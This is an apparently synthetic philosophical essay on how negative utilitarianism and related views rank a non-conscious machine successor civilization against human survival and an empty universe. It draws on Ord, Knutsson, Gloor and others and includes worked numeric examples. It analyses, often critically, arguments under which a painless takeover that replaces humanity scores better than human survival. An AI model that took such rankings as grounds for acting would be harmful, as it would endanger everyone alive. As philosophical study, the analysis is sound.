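# How suffering-focused ethics ranks a non-conscious successor civilization against human survival

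## Which outcomes are being ranked, and by what kinds of view?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. The most extreme is strict negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, and that happiness has no value in itself. Milder views give happiness some weight. Antinatalism, a closely related view, holds that bringing new people into existence is wrong, or always a harm.

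Suppose that capable machines one day replace humanity, and that they have no experiences. Strict negative utilitarianism appears to rank this outcome above continued human survival, because nothing in it suffers, and exactly level with an empty universe. Most people would rank it close to the worst possible outcome. Whether the negative utilitarian ranking really follows, which suffering-focused views imply it, and what it would commit anyone to doing are separate questions, and answering them requires a clear description of the outcomes first.

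### Three outcomes

Human survival means that human life continues, possibly for a very long time, with both goods such as friendship and music and harms such as cancer and bereavement. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another ten million years. The philosopher Torres (2025) uses this figure in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* to show how much may be at stake in human extinction.

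In the empty universe there is no sentient being and no civilization. Stars burn and planets turn, and that is all.

The non-conscious successor is harder to imagine. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described a technologically advanced society full of structures smarter and more intricate than anything today, in which no being has a welfare that matters morally. He called it, "in a sense", an uninhabited society. He reused the passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), adding the well-known image of a Disneyland with no children. Such a society could have mines, power stations and chip factories. Its machines could trade with one another, prove theorems and send probes to other stars, and some might produce fluent sentences about how they feel. But none of them would feel anything, so all that wealth would benefit nobody.

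Bostrom describes how a non-conscious civilization could develop from uploads, people whose minds run as software on computers. To save effort, an upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to phrase its thoughts, then an executive module to run its affairs. Competition gradually squeezes out uploads who insist on doing everything themselves. This leaves a dense economy of modules, quite possibly with no conscious mind. Bostrom compares it to a corporation or a state, which is complex and gets things done but, most people assume, has no consciousness beyond that of its members. The economy of modules may not have even conscious members. Bostrom presented this scenario to undermine the belief that evolution, left to itself, leads somewhere good, and did not predict that it would happen.

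The same paper describes a second bleak scenario, in which competition leaves conscious workers doing endless, repetitive drudgery. These workers can suffer, which distinguishes the scenario from a non-conscious successor civilization in the way that matters most on a suffering-focused view.

Unless otherwise noted, the successor world contains no sentient beings, including animals. This simplifying assumption is artificial, and the rankings depend heavily on it. A real takeover might well leave fish and insects alive, or create machines that suffer without anyone having intended it. The comparison with human survival would then depend on how those animals or machines fared, which would make it hard to see what a given view implies about mindless replacement itself.

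The phrase "human extinction" is also ambiguous. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use "humanity" in many ways, with no clear agreement on what it means. Torres points out that many futurists count our successors as human, even wholly non-biological ones, while some require them to have a moral status comparable to ours. Humanity would survive in Bostrom's uninhabited society on the looser definition but would presumably be extinct on the stricter one, since it is hard to see what would give a thing without any experience a moral status like ours. Here, "human survival" means that human life itself continues.

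### What a ranking is

A being is conscious if it has any experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that being. It is sentient if some of its experiences feel good or bad. In principle, a mind that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient. The non-conscious successor is neither, but it is intelligent in the sense that it pursues goals effectively. The scenario assumes that such intelligence can exist without experience, which philosophers of mind dispute. The ranking applies only if such a world is possible.

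An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, as distinct from a theory of what anyone ought to do. For example, it might be better overall if a stranger gave one of her kidneys to a patient who needs it, and still be wrong for a surgeon to take it from her. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides negative utilitarianism into an axiology that ranks outcomes by their suffering and consequentialism, the claim that the right act is whichever one leads to the best outcome. Someone could accept the axiology but reject consequentialism, and so rank an outcome highest without having a duty to bring it about.

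One outcome can also be better than another without being good. Owing nothing is better than owing a thousand pounds, but it does not make anyone rich. Similarly, a person can think an empty universe is better than human survival without thinking that anything about an empty universe is good. People horrified by this ranking often take it as praise of emptiness. They are sometimes right, but the ranking alone does not imply such praise.

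Finally, a ranking can contain ties. If two outcomes are exactly equally good, the axiology gives no reason to prefer either, and someone who follows it has to choose, in Ord's word, "arbitrarily". A tie is more definite than a refusal to compare, because the smallest change in whatever the view measures will break it. If only suffering counts, and neither the successor world nor the empty universe contains any, then adding one animal in pain to the successor world makes it worse than the empty one.

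### Going extinct and being extinct

The question of whether human extinction would be bad can be about the process by which the species ends or about the state of affairs afterwards. Torres separates the two with the example of two people who both say that a pandemic that kills everyone would be terrible. The first means only that roughly eight billion people would suffer and die early. The second means this too, but thinks it is even worse that all the people who would have lived in the future never will. Both think that going extinct would be bad, but only the second thinks that being extinct would be bad as well.

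A thought experiment that Torres takes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates the disagreement. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second eliminates humanity's entire future.

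Torres names three positions that grow out of this. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct is bad. The situation gets steadily worse as deaths approach 100%, but no worse after the last death. If everyone freely chose to have no children and the species died out without distress, nothing bad would have happened. On *further-loss views*, such as Parfit's, the situation becomes sharply worse at the last death, because being extinct is a loss in its own right. Even a peaceful, voluntary extinction would then be a tragedy. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in 1874 that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

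*Pro-extinctionist views*, by contrast, hold that the deaths would still be bad, but that the state that follows would be better than continued human life. Despite the label, nearly all people who hold these views oppose any route to extinction that involves killing or suffering, and several would allow only voluntary childlessness.

The scheme was designed to compare human survival with human extinction, though Torres has since applied it to extinction caused by AI. A successor civilization raises the further question of whether it matters what humanity leaves behind. Two people could agree that extinction is better than survival and still disagree about whether a planet of active but non-conscious machines is better than an empty one.

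### Where the suffering-focused views come from

The modern discussion goes back to two endnotes in Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper proposed replacing the utilitarian formula of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He wrote that suffering and happiness are not morally symmetrical, and that helping those who suffer is much more urgent than increasing the happiness of people who are already doing well.

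Later readers have tended to overlook the context of Popper's formula. He offered it as one fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", and placed it between two others, tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant and resistance to tyranny through institutions and laws rather than reliance on the kindness of rulers. One of his worries about maximizing happiness was that it seemed likely to produce a benevolent dictatorship. The second endnote belongs to a chapter in which he defends "piecemeal engineering", the gradual repair of society by attacking its most urgent evils one at a time, with measures such as health insurance and arbitration courts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* lists the evils he had in mind in later work: poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease. The chapter criticizes reformers who want to clear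 away existing society and start again, yet Popper's formula is now best known for seeming to recommend ending all life.

That encyclopedia entry also credits Popper with the term "negative utilitarianism", but his critic R. N. Smart coined it in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a short reply to Popper centered on a ruler who could painlessly destroy the human race. According to Ord, Popper, the view's supposed founder, answered that Smart's unpleasant conclusion would probably follow if minimizing suffering were the test of right action, but that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for governments. Ord, who opposes the view, knows of no mainstream philosopher who has held it.

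The milder versions differ in how much they let happiness count. On what Ord calls lexical negative utilitarianism, happiness has value, but no amount of it can make up for any suffering, however slight, so in practice it only breaks ties. A lexical threshold view applies that rule only to severe suffering, so enough happiness can make up for a pinprick but not for sufficiently deep agony. On a weighted view (Ord's "weak" version), happiness can outweigh any suffering, but it takes more happiness than the amount of suffering it offsets. Some classical utilitarians sound like negative utilitarians because they believe that most lives contain more suffering than happiness, or that working to reduce suffering is usually more effective. They still want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, with both weighing the same.

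Antinatalism has a different ancestry, which includes the German pessimists of the nineteenth century, above all Arthur Schopenhauer. He thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon, but he never concluded that people should stop having children. The best-known modern antinatalist is David Benatar, whose *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Antinatalism is about starting lives, and by itself it implies nothing about machines or about ending the lives of people who already exist.

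### Why the successor looks like a catastrophe from elsewhere

Finneron-Burns notes that many philosophers assume human extinction would be bad and go straight on to how to prevent it. Classical utilitarians would agree that it is bad if they expect the future to hold more happiness than suffering. The successor world contains neither, so its total is zero, and it lacks everything that Sagan's 500 trillion people might have enjoyed. Other further-loss theorists would add the end of love, art and moral choice, or of any memory of the dead. The machines might carry on some human projects, and could conceivably finish physics, but nobody would be there to understand the result. Someone with an equivalence view would count none of this as a loss, but would still call the replacement a catastrophe if it came about by force, because that would mean killing everyone alive.

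Bostrom considers his uninhabited society valueless because it lacks anyone who could benefit from it. His objection would not apply to a society of conscious machines with lives worth living, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. Under strict negative utilitarianism, the absence of anyone who could benefit is not bad, because a benefit that nobody misses is not a form of suffering.

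## Why would suffering count and happiness not?

To say that nothing is missing from a world of unfeeling machines, a strict negative utilitarian must hold that happiness has no value of its own. Many people think that suffering matters more than happiness, but few start out thinking that happiness matters only as relief from something worse. Philosophers have defended this view with arguments from moral urgency, what pleasure feels like, the nature of craving and the logic of desire, and someone could accept one of these arguments while rejecting the rest.

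### Urgency

Popper thought it more urgent to relieve misery than to make contented people happier, and wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help. Vinding (2022) collects many of his remarks on the subject in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, a defence of suffering-focused views. In one of them, Popper calls the fight against suffering a duty and care for other people's happiness a privilege that belongs among close friends.

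The argument from there to strict negative utilitarianism has to go roughly as follows. Suffering gives other people a reason to act, but a lack of extra happiness gives them no reason if the person who lacks it isn't troubled by that. Only reasons of this kind bear on how good an outcome is, so extra happiness never makes an outcome better. In a world with no experience, nobody could appeal for anything, so nothing is missing.

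The argument is weakest where it infers that happiness has no value because suffering is more urgent. An ambulance call is more urgent than a piano lesson, but the lesson still has value. Urgency supports putting suffering first, but so does a view that values happiness and gives suffering more weight.

Ord suspects that Popper's comparison persuades people because one person in it is badly off and the other is doing well. Anyone who wants to help the worst off first will agree with Popper, whatever they think of happiness. To separate concern for the worst off from the view that suffering matters more than happiness, Ord imagines a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. He thinks anyone drawn to helping the wretched person is at least partly moved by concern for the worst off.

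Vinding objects that the test is flawed because a little happiness would normally ease a wretched person's misery. He would rather compare preventing extreme suffering in someone otherwise very well off with giving wretched people pleasures that relieve none of their discomfort. He suspects that most people would prevent the suffering. They probably would, but preventing extreme suffering would also take priority on many views that give happiness a lot of weight. A fair test of whether happiness counts for nothing would leave suffering out of the comparison. If giving the wretched people those pleasures left nobody worse off, would it really make no difference whether they got them?

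### A ceiling on how good life can feel

The philosopher Simon Knutsson does not ask anyone to ignore happiness. He doubts that there is any, in the sense that the debate requires.

Knutsson (2022) defends the claim that no experience feels better than a completely undisturbed one. By "undisturbed" he means free from a long list of troubles. He takes 52 of them, such as ache and agitation, from an encyclopedia entry on hedonism and adds dozens more, including impatience, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden on others. He also believes, though his paper does not depend on it, that no experience is better than neutral, even when people feel awe, gratitude or excitement.

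Suppose the value of a life depends only on how its experiences feel. If none of them feels better than neutral, a life can be worse than neutral but never better, and what people call happiness is only a smaller shortfall from neutral. A classical utilitarian who accepted both premises would have to agree with the strict negative utilitarian in every case, because total happiness would always be zero. Knutsson's claim is about how experiences feel, not which are better, so it doesn't supply the premise about value.

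He gives several reasons for the ceiling. Every difference in how good people feel seems to him to come from a difference in how much they are bothered. People who appear to be chasing pleasure may be trying to escape boredom or frustration. He also understands how an experience can have something wrong with it, but can't make sense of the idea that one could be better than neutral.

Epicurus held a similar view, and critics since Cicero have offered counterexamples. In a modern one, someone who is warm, full and not thirsty eats a chocolate bon-bon and greatly enjoys it. Knutsson answers that a person can be warm and full and still be bored, tense or vaguely dissatisfied, and the chocolate may help with that. He finds some disturbance whenever he attends to his own experience, even if it is only the slight discomfort of the floor pressing against his feet. He also cites Roger Thisdell, a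 meditation teacher who rates his own well-being as exceptionally high. Thisdell reports some disturbance in every experience he attends to, and says that a drug known for producing extreme bliss felt no better than the closest he has come to being undisturbed.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raised an objection in correspondence with Knutsson. If two experiences contain exactly the same disturbance, but one also includes the taste of a good dessert, the one with the dessert presumably feels better. It is hard to see why the dessert should stop making a difference when the disturbance is removed from both. Knutsson replies that the dessert may never have made a difference. Desserts normally cheer people up by relieving boredom or want, and the taste may add nothing once the example rules out that relief.

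Replies like this make the view hard to refute, but they also weaken the case for it. If people easily overlook their own disturbances, and perhaps nobody has ever had an undisturbed experience, then introspection is poor evidence that no experience feels better than an undisturbed one. Knutsson claims only that the idea remains "a reasonable contender", which seems about right.

### Craving

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) develops a theory of well-being from Buddhist and Epicurean ideas. On this theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for something about the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or a walker's need for her shoes to stop pinching. The stronger the craving, the worse the moment. Preferences are different, because a student can prefer to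 finish her degree while she is asleep but cannot crave anything then.

On this account, suffering is bad because of the craving in it. People with pain asymbolia report feeling pain but not minding it, and Gloor suggests that there may be no moral reason to prevent a pain that nobody wants to end. Pleasure is useful because it fills a person's attention and leaves no room for cravings. But if a moment is bad only insofar as it contains a craving, more pleasure cannot improve a contented moment, which contains none.

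Gloor illustrates this with someone lying in bed half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. If she walked through the cold for a minute, she could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of her life, but she would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly fine for her to stay in bed.

It does seem fine, but a hedonist, who thinks that more pleasure is always better, can agree and still believe that two hours of bliss would have made the night better. Gloor allows that a hedonist could accept much of his description of craving and still value more happiness over less, and that neuroscience alone could not settle the matter. He also doesn't think that people who make pleasure their goal are making a mistake. Tranquilism is a precise version of the idea that contentment lacks nothing, but it offers little to anyone who doesn't already find that idea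 attractive.

Gloor counts non-consciousness, and so a world with no experience, "among the best states of affairs", level with bliss and deep meditative peace, because nothing in it is a problem for anyone. He acknowledges that his definition covers only moments of experience and so does not strictly imply this ranking, but he calls the ranking a straightforward extension. Citing the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, he notes that hedonists make a similar extra assumption when they give unconsciousness the same value as a neutral experience.

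The argument relies heavily on that assumption. According to Voorhoeve, Epicurus held that the most valuable pleasures arise in a state of tranquillity, and only a living being can be tranquil. Someone could accept this view of pleasure and still think that a contented person has something valuable that a lifeless object lacks.

Gloor does not go nearly as far as strict negative utilitarianism. He presents tranquilism as a theory of the value of experiences, and allows that other things may matter too, such as whether people achieve their goals. He writes that an empty world is in one sense better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones, but that stronger reasons may override this judgement.

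### Desires that nobody has

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) reaches a similar result without any claim about how life feels. He assumes that the goodness of a world depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good, a position he calls antifrustrationism. A frustrated preference makes the world worse, and satisfying it only makes the world as good as it would have been without the preference. On this view, we should satisfy the preferences of people who exist, but we do no good by creating extra people to satisfy.

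This idea is appealing when the desire is pointless. Suppose a pill gave someone a fervent wish for the number of pebbles on a certain beach to be even, and the number is already even. His wish comes true at once, but it is hard to believe that the world has improved, or that anyone has a reason to hand out more pills. The idea is less convincing for a mother's wish to see her children grow up. If she does see it, she seems to have gained something that would be missing if she, her children and her wish had never existed.

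On Fehige's view, a world without preferences lacks nothing, but a non-conscious successor civilization might not be such a world. A preference can be frustrated without anyone feeling it. If an author wants her letters burned and her executor publishes them after her death, he frustrates her wish although she never finds out. The machines would also pursue goals and sometimes fail. If those goals count as preferences, the machine world contains frustration and is worse than an empty universe. If only conscious beings have preferences in the sense that matters, the machines have none to frustrate, and their world is equal in value to an empty one.

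### A utopia reduced to muzak

Ord's 2013 essay is the most cited attack on these ideas within effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible. Ord had been surprised to find that some of his friends in the movement called themselves negative utilitarians. Knutsson (2016) complained that the essay made strong claims without pointing readers to published work that challenged them. In his reply to Ord, Vinding disputes even the remark that negative utilitarianism has no mainstream supporters. He quotes Knutsson's list of supporters, which includes Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who placed themselves in "the negative utilitarian family", and Thomas Metzinger, who has proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism".

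Ord argues against the strict view by imagining a utopia full of love, excitement and joy, with no suffering. Something threatens to destroy almost all of this happiness and leave the inhabitants with muzak and potatoes as their only mild pleasures, and one person can stop it. Ord calls strict negative utilitarianism "devastatingly callous" because it gives that person no reason to act when nobody would suffer either way.

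Vinding replies that the story is biased because words like "threat" and "losing" suggest that the inhabitants would miss their former joys. Missing them would be a form of suffering, which would give a negative utilitarian reason to step in. To remove this bias, he imagines choosing, before any world exists, between creating blissful beings and creating perfectly untroubled ones. He sees nothing clearly wrong with choosing the untroubled ones. On the charge of callousness, he agrees with the negative utilitarian philosopher David Pearce that callousness means indifference to someone's suffering, not a failure to make happy people happier.

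Vinding is right about the wording, but his version does not remove the difficulty. Strict negative utilitarianism permits creating the untroubled beings, and it also implies that the two worlds are equally good, even if the bliss required no sacrifice. Anyone who thinks joy is even slightly worth giving when it requires no sacrifice disagrees with that view.

Ord expected nearly all negative utilitarians to retreat at this point to the lexical version, in which happiness breaks ties when suffering is equal. Vinding doubts this because, he says, many Buddhists and Epicureans consider untroubled contentment just as good as intense pleasure.

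### The rose thorn

The retreat does not help with Ord's next case, in which one inhabitant of the utopia pricks her thumb on a rose thorn. The pain is tiny, and she finds that the pleasure of smelling the rose already outweighs it. If no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, it would still be obligatory to reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick. The strict view gives the same result, and also ranks the whole utopia below an empty universe because of that one prick.

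The pinprick objection applies only if the prick counts as suffering. If the woman barely notices it and wants nothing to change, she has no craving, and on Gloor's account nothing bad has happened to her. But some pinpricks do cause real distress, even if it is brief and trivial, and one such moment is enough for the objection to apply.

Vinding's defence is that when suffering dominates a moment, the experience at that moment is itself a victim, and it is far from obvious that pleasure at other moments makes up for its suffering. This treats a person rather like a crowd in which one member suffers so that the others can enjoy themselves. The woman in the garden may disagree. She remembers both the thorn and the rose, and if she says the rose was worth the thorn, it seems odd to overrule her on behalf of one of her moments.

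He again asks us to start from a neutral point, before any world exists, so that nobody has to be driven out of paradise. The choice is then between a world in which everyone is untroubled and an ecstatic world in which someone briefly suffers, and only the ecstatic world contains a victim. He adds that our intuitions about the case may reflect side effects that the example excludes. In ordinary life, knowledge, motivation and autonomy prevent far more suffering than a pinprick involves, so a negative utilitarian would make great sacrifices to protect them. These are fair warnings about the example, but even with every side effect removed, negative utilitarianism still ranks a paradise containing one trivial pain as worse than no world at all.

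Vinding's argument is stronger when he turns to classical utilitarianism, which implies that enough tiny pleasures can outweigh any number of lives of extreme suffering. He imagines someone's mother dying after prolonged torture and blissful lives in sealed-off simulations taking her place. With enough bliss, a classical utilitarian has to count this as a great improvement. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many of the common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism, and so do little to decide between the two theories. He looked for new objections without counterparts, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that those have counterparts too.

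This helps only against classical utilitarians. Someone who believes neither that a pinprick can spoil a paradise nor that bliss can outweigh torture can reject both theories, and a lexical threshold view seems to fit what they believe.

Ord also argues against that view, using a long series of pains that runs from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh the agony. Ord argues that to avoid this conclusion, a threshold theorist must accept a strange jump somewhere, such as a barely detectable increase in pain that makes things infinitely worse.

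Vinding, drawing on Knutsson, answers that Ord assumes value can be represented by real numbers and added up, which a lexical theorist denies. The theorist can say that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without saying that it is "infinitely worse", and she need not draw a sharp line. This answers the mathematical point, but some oddity remains, since happiness can make up for pains at one end of the series and not at the other, and she still has to explain how that changes along the way.

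### Trading pain for pleasure

Ord's main objection applies to every version of negative utilitarianism. People constantly accept some suffering for the sake of happiness. They go to the gym or sprint for a bus to get to the theatre on time, and on most theories of well-being their lives can go better as a result. If everyone wants to accept five units of suffering in return for ten of happiness, with both measured by how much they affect a person's well-being, a strict negative utilitarian must oppose the trade even though everyone gains, and so must anyone who counts suffering as, say, ten times as important as happiness.

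Vinding thinks that many of these apparent trades of pain for pleasure actually prevent other suffering. Exercise prevents ill health and restlessness, good food relieves cravings, and getting to the theatre on time avoids embarrassment and regret. When people do accept pain purely for pleasure, they may be making a mistake, as smokers often do. He also argues that a weighted view can avoid Ord's conclusion by holding that suffering of a given intensity lowers a person's well-being more than happiness of the same intensity raises it. And people might refuse trades that a classical utilitarian would want them to accept, such as intense suffering now for a larger amount of intense pleasure later.

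The idea that people are really seeking relief explains the gym example well, but it explains less well why someone who has thought the matter over calmly, and has no craving to relieve, would still accept an hour of pain for a year of joy. Gloor can accommodate her preference more easily than a strict negative utilitarian can, because he allows that achieving her considered goals might matter even if it did not improve her experiences.

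Ord's examples involve people who already exist, so even if he is right about all of this, it does not follow that a world without people lacks anything. He mentions views in population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist, on which it is good to make existing people happier but not good to add new happy people. Someone who held such a view could value happiness and still think that a world of unfeeling machines lacked nothing once humanity had gone.

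### Consciousness for its own sake

So far the dispute has been about whether experiences feel good and whether desires are satisfied. But perhaps experience itself is valuable, whether or not it is pleasant, and a lifeless universe would lack that value.

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* says that a utilitarian could condemn the destruction of humanity because it would cut happiness short. A footnote adds that conscious experience is perhaps "so remarkable in itself" that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", a phrase Smart borrowed from South Sea Pidgin. He then partly withdrew the suggestion, writing that "the metaphysics of this feeling are odd". If he was right, a conscious mind that watched the sunrise without enjoying it would still have a value that a galaxy of non-conscious machines would lack.

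Smart did not explain what was odd, but one difficulty is that if humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so nobody has lost any daylight. A negative utilitarian can appeal to Epicurus, whom Gloor quotes as saying that while we exist death is not present, and when death is present we do not exist. If death deprives nobody, never being born can hardly do so.

People who do think death is bad may feel pushed in the opposite direction. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) describes how its author once thought the absence of sentience tragic, mostly because he wanted to be consistent. He believed that death is bad and that it is merely a reduction in the amount of sentience. Since not creating a happy life also leaves less sentience in the world, he concluded that it must be just as bad. He found this counterintuitive but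 accepted it because the alternative was to change his view of death.

Consistency does not require either choice. People who die usually wanted to go on living and had plans that death cuts off, whereas people who are never conceived have no wishes or plans. As Vinding points out, some forms of negative utilitarianism hold that thwarting a wish to live is bad in itself, even if the death is painless. Death can therefore be a serious harm even if an uninhabited universe is not a tragedy.

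Someone who values consciousness could also drop the appeal to deprivation and say that a universe with experience in it is better, though not better *for* anyone. A negative utilitarian may find this mysterious, but she thinks an empty universe is better than human survival, and nobody in an empty universe is better off either. Her best answer is that if humanity survives, things will go badly for some people, who then have a complaint against survival, while nobody could have a complaint against emptiness. But anyone who already believes that something can be good without being good for anyone has no reason to accept that only complaints count.

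The belief that experience is valuable whatever it is like has its own awkward consequence, that a universe whose only inhabitant is in constant torment has something in its favour that an empty universe lacks. A defender could reply that the torment far outweighs this value. Or she could say that experience is valuable only when it is at least bearable, but then it is less clear that she values consciousness in itself rather than a life that goes tolerably well.

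## How does negative utilitarianism rank the three outcomes?

Strict negative utilitarianism gives each outcome a single number. Take every sentient being in the outcome, estimate how much it suffers over its life, add up the estimates and put a minus sign in front. If *n* beings suffer the amounts s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of the outcome is

V = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Classical utilitarianism also counts each being's happiness, h, and subtracts the suffering from it:

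V = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) − (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

*The World Destruction Argument* (Knutsson 2017) uses the two sums to define right action. On the negative theory, acting rightly means leaving a total of negative well-being "at least as small as" the total any alternative would leave. On the classical theory, it means leaving a balance of positive over negative well-being that no alternative would exceed. "Negative well-being" is a slightly broader term than "suffering". On both theories, only well-being has value for its own sake.

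Past human suffering is the same in all three outcomes, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

### A worked example

Suppose human survival would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering from now on. The non-conscious successor and the empty universe contain no sentient beings, so in each of them total happiness and total suffering are zero.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Negative utilitarian value | Classical utilitarian value |
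|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 1,000 | 100 | −100 | 900 |
| Non-conscious successor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Negative utilitarianism ranks the successor and the empty universe equally, and both above human survival. Classical utilitarianism also ranks those two equally, but below human survival.

The 1,000 units of happiness do not affect the negative utilitarian ranking. If human happiness rose to a million units, survival would still score −100. If suffering fell to a single unit, survival would score −1 and still rank last. The three outcomes would tie only if the human future contained no suffering at all. A negative utilitarian can therefore rank these outcomes without measuring anything, as long as she knows that somebody will suffer if humanity survives. A classical utilitarian has to know whether happiness exceeds suffering, which requires a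 common scale for the two.

The real total may not be positive. In his essay on empty worlds, Knutsson notes that even Derek Parfit, who thought it vital that human history should continue, was only "weakly inclined to believe" that the past had been worth it. The philosopher Joseph Mendola thinks the actual world is worse than nothing. Counting animals makes the total look worse. Knutsson cites two experts who scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave beef cattle 6 and 2, but they gave caged laying hens, which are far more numerous, −8 and −7. These are rough judgements. But if human survival added another 1,000 units of suffering on farms, its classical value would fall from 900 to −100, and classical utilitarians would also rank it below a world of unfeeling machines.

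The ranking so far assumes that the takeover causes no suffering. Suppose instead that it causes 20 units through injury, terror and grief. The successor now scores −20, so negative utilitarianism still ranks it above human survival, at −100, but below an empty universe that came about painlessly. The successor would rank below human survival only if the takeover caused more than 100 units of suffering, and that threshold rises with the length of the human future the takeover cuts off. If people would otherwise suffer 100 units a century for ten centuries, the successor would still rank above human survival after a takeover that caused 900 units.

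The deaths themselves add nothing to the 20 units. If everyone died at the same moment in their sleep, nobody would be frightened or left to grieve, and the takeover would score zero. Many people will find this conclusion harder to accept than anything the theory implies about machines.

### Why the machines' achievements add nothing

The successor civilization might complete physics and write string quartets, but negative utilitarianism would still value it at zero because its world contains no suffering to relieve. A civilization that filled the galaxy would rank the same as a single automated factory or bare rock.

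Classical utilitarianism also ranks the non-conscious successor equal to an empty universe, because machines that feel nothing have no well-being. It differs from negative utilitarianism in where it ranks human survival. Anyone who thinks the successor civilization is better than an empty universe must reject both theories and hold that something besides well-being matters.

Knutsson sketches a mixed theory on which beauty has value for its own sake. The carved moon might then make the successor better than the empty universe. Gloor's tranquilism leaves room for a similar addition because it covers only the value of experiences. Someone could believe that a contented person lacks nothing and also that quartets make the universe better, but she would have to believe this even of quartets that nobody will ever hear. Much of what people value in music seems to be the experience of listening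 to it or playing it, which the machines don't have.

Negative utilitarianism permits any act that leads to a total of suffering at least as small as every alternative would, so it permits either choice in a tie. If someone could bring about only the non-conscious successor or the empty universe, and both routes were painless, she would act rightly whichever she chose. She could toss a coin, or build the machines because she liked the idea of something carrying on.

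Doubt about whether the machines feel anything is enough to break the tie between the successor and the empty universe. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the machines would suffer 50 units in total, the expected value of the successor falls to −0.5. An equal chance that they would enjoy 50 units of happiness restores the tie for a classical utilitarian, but a negative utilitarian doesn't count the happiness. She can be indifferent between the two outcomes only if she is certain that the machines feel nothing, or if she thinks that whatever they feel could not be unpleasant.

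### Best possible, but not good

Zero is the highest score a world can get under negative utilitarianism, because no world can contain less than no suffering. Classical utilitarianism allows scores above and below zero, with no upper limit.

In *My moral view*, Knutsson (2023) calls an empty world "the best possible world" but also writes that he "would not say that an empty world would be good". The two statements are consistent because an outcome can be the best possible without having positive value, and Knutsson thinks nothing has positive value.

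An outcome can also be "best possible" while tied with others. In his essay on empty worlds, Knutsson states the claim as an empty world being at least as good as any other possible state of the world. He quotes Fehige, who wrote that "nothing can be better than an empty world". A population of perfectly untroubled people could be just as good, and for a strict negative utilitarian, so could a civilization of non-conscious machines.

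Knutsson finds "better" and "worse" easier to accept than "good" and "bad", and he doubts that a world or an experience could be better than flawless. Someone who disagrees will compare a merely flawless world to a blank page, which contains no mistakes but fails as an essay. A teacher who marked only for spelling would give the blank page full marks, and should change the marking scheme.

Negative utilitarians who refuse to call an empty universe good will still choose it over human survival if they always pick the outcome with the least suffering. Their refusal therefore does little to reassure anyone worried about what they would choose.

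Knutsson himself doesn't choose in that way. He rejects overarching moral theories, and he thinks being honest and considerate is fundamental to morality, not just a means to good results. He also thinks some things besides suffering are bad in themselves, though less important. These include immoral acts, ruined life projects and fulfilled aversions, where things are as someone does not want them to be. On this view, if a machine without experience could have its projects ruined, or could be averse to something that then happened, the machine world would contain something bad, and the empty universe would be better.

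### Frustration that nobody feels

Negative preference utilitarianism adds up frustrated preferences instead of suffering, gives more weight to stronger preferences, and ranks outcomes by how little frustration they contain. A preference is frustrated when the world doesn't match it, whether or not anybody notices.

In *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, Chao (2012) imagines the painless killing of a hermit no one knows about. The killing causes no suffering, but it frustrates the hermit's wish to go on living.

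If negative utilitarianism counts frustrated preferences as bad, even a painless takeover counts against the successor. Suppose that human survival would contain 100 units of frustration, and that a painless takeover would frustrate 60 units' worth of people's wishes to stay alive, see their friends and go to next week's concert. If the machines have no preferences of their own, the successor scores −60 and still ranks above human survival at −100. If the takeover frustrated 150 units' worth of wishes instead, human survival would rank higher.

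Chao thinks negative utilitarianism escapes the charge that it favours destroying the world, because it counts thwarting these wishes as a harm. However, he treats killing existing people and creating new ones as separate questions, and a ranking of whole outcomes has to combine them. The harm of thwarting the wishes of people now alive is fixed, but the total frustration grows with every new generation. If humanity would otherwise last long enough, those later frustrations outweigh the harm of the takeover, and negative utilitarianism again ranks the successor above human survival.

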